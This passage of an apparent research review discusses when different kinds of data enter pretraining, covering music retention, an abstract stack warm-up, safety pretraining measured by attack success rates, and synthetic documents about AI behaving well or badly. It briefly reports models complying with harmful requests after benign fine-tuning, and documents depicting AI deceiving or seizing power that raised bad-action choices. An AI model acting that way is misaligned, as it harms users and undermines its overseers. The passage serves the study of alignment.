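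Right after the music stage, the models that had seen all their music text in that stage were the best at predicting music. After the chemistry stage, the ranking reversed, and the models that had seen more music during pretraining had lost less of their ability to predict it. This held with 30 million, 150 million and 300 million tokens of music. Among models that saw the same total amount of music, seeing more of it early therefore improved retention but not initial learning. Feng and colleagues recommend dividing the data between pretraining and the music stage.

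A test right after training would not have shown this benefit. In another experiment, the team trained each model on music until the model stopped improving. All reached nearly the same loss, but those that also had music in their pretraining data forgot less of it later.

"Early" here means spread throughout pretraining, so the models may have retained the music better because they learned it alongside other text rather than because they learned it early in training. Mixing the music into only the last quarter of pretraining would distinguish between the two explanations.

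Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that the very beginning of training matters. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, they gave a 135-million-parameter model a short warm-up on an artificial task before training it on 2.7 billion tokens of web text. Each example in the task lists items being added to and removed from a stack, where the last item in is the first out, and the model has to predict what remains. The warm-up added only about 1% to the training data.

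After fine-tuning, this model scored up to 3.9 F1 points higher than one without the warm-up on questions that require several linked facts, but it was no better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing the stack examples into the web text was far less effective, and using them after pretraining gave no benefit. Warming up on a queue task instead, where the first item in is the first out, did not help.

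The effect of data order lasted through billions of tokens, but this does not quite prove that there is a critical period. The late version trained only on stack operations just before fine-tuning, which may have disrupted the model's language skills. Briefly returning to web text before fine-tuning would test for that. In the mixed version, the stack examples may have been too spread out for the model to master the task. The result also shows only that starting with abstract data helped, and gives no evidence that starting with ordinary text does harm.

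### Safety data

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that fine-tuning only hides unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text after rewriting harmful passages to explain the dangers. They also added moral lessons, dialogues in which harmful requests are refused, and a tag that marks harmful text. When the finished model generates text, a search method called SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

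The team measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. After instruction tuning with safety examples, the rate was close to zero for every model. The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful. The rate rose to 38.8% for the model with ordinary pretraining, but only to 8.4% for the model with the full set of measures. Removing harmful text without replacing it led to a higher rate than ordinary pretraining did, at 43.8%.

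To test timing, Maini and colleagues compared a model that saw tags in pretraining with one that saw them only in instruction tuning. After training on mathematics, the attack success rates were about 8% and 30%, respectively. But the first model saw tags in far more text. It also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, which had already lowered the rate to 20.0% without tags. The early tags may therefore account for only the drop from 20% to 8%, and introducing them later in pretraining might have worked just as well.

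Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested later starts with the same measures and model size. Their models trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data entered at the beginning, after 20%, after 60% or never, and until then the models saw only safe text. The best start depended on the test:

| Test | Safest start |
|---|---|
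| Ordinary sampling, before and after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% |
| SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against prompts optimised to break the model | 20% or 60% |

Using the safety mixture from the start of training was best for most of the SafeBeam tests, perhaps because the method needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text. More training on the mixture could produce that link as easily as earlier training. The model that started at 0% trained on the mixture for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for one at 60%.

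Sam and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that timing must matter too because more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. This evidence is suggestive, but a medium amount of safety data might be best regardless of when it is introduced. The error bars also seem to reflect repeated sampling from each model rather than repeated pretraining, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the pattern. The results are evidence against a strict early deadline, since delaying safety data until after the first 120 billion tokens did no visible harm under ordinary sampling.

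### Text about how AI systems behave

Training data also includes a great deal of text about AI, including stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model acts as an assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For some models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and act well.

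These documents appeared throughout training, only in midtraining, or only in an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens. The team asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the bad one. For the last column, the team also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Placement of the documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
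|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, placing the documents later worked better. After post-training, the model trained on documents throughout was slightly ahead, but the model trained on them only in the final stage kept about 90% of the improvement without the prompt and nearly all of it with the prompt, using less than a tenth as many documents.

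Midtraining was less successful, keeping about four fifths of the improvement with the prompt but only half without it. The final stage may have worked better because the documents made up half of its data, compared with 1% in midtraining. The learning rate rose to the same peak at the start of both stages, so a low starting rate doesn't explain the difference. To compare timing with equal amounts of data, the team would need to either spread 0.5 billion tokens over the whole run or put all 5.5 billion at the end.

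Experiments with documents about badly behaved AI give the clearest evidence against an early critical period for dispositions. When these documents were included throughout training, the model chose the bad action 50.8% of the time before post-training and 26.9% afterwards, a lower rate than that of the model without added documents. When they were included in the final stage, the rate was 73.5% before post-training and 45.7% afterwards, so only the late documents left lasting harm on this test. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct.

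The team trained each version once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent. The documents also covered the same scenarios as these questions, but the placements ranked in the same order on a separate set of questions for which the team had written no documents.

Heavier post-training may weaken the effect. In one experiment for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers midtrained a 26-billion-parameter model on a charter of principles and then trained it with reinforcement learning. When the model answered without written reasoning, its choices differed from a control model's by only 8%. When it reasoned in writing, it often brought in ideas from the charter and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but it still made the same choice as the control.
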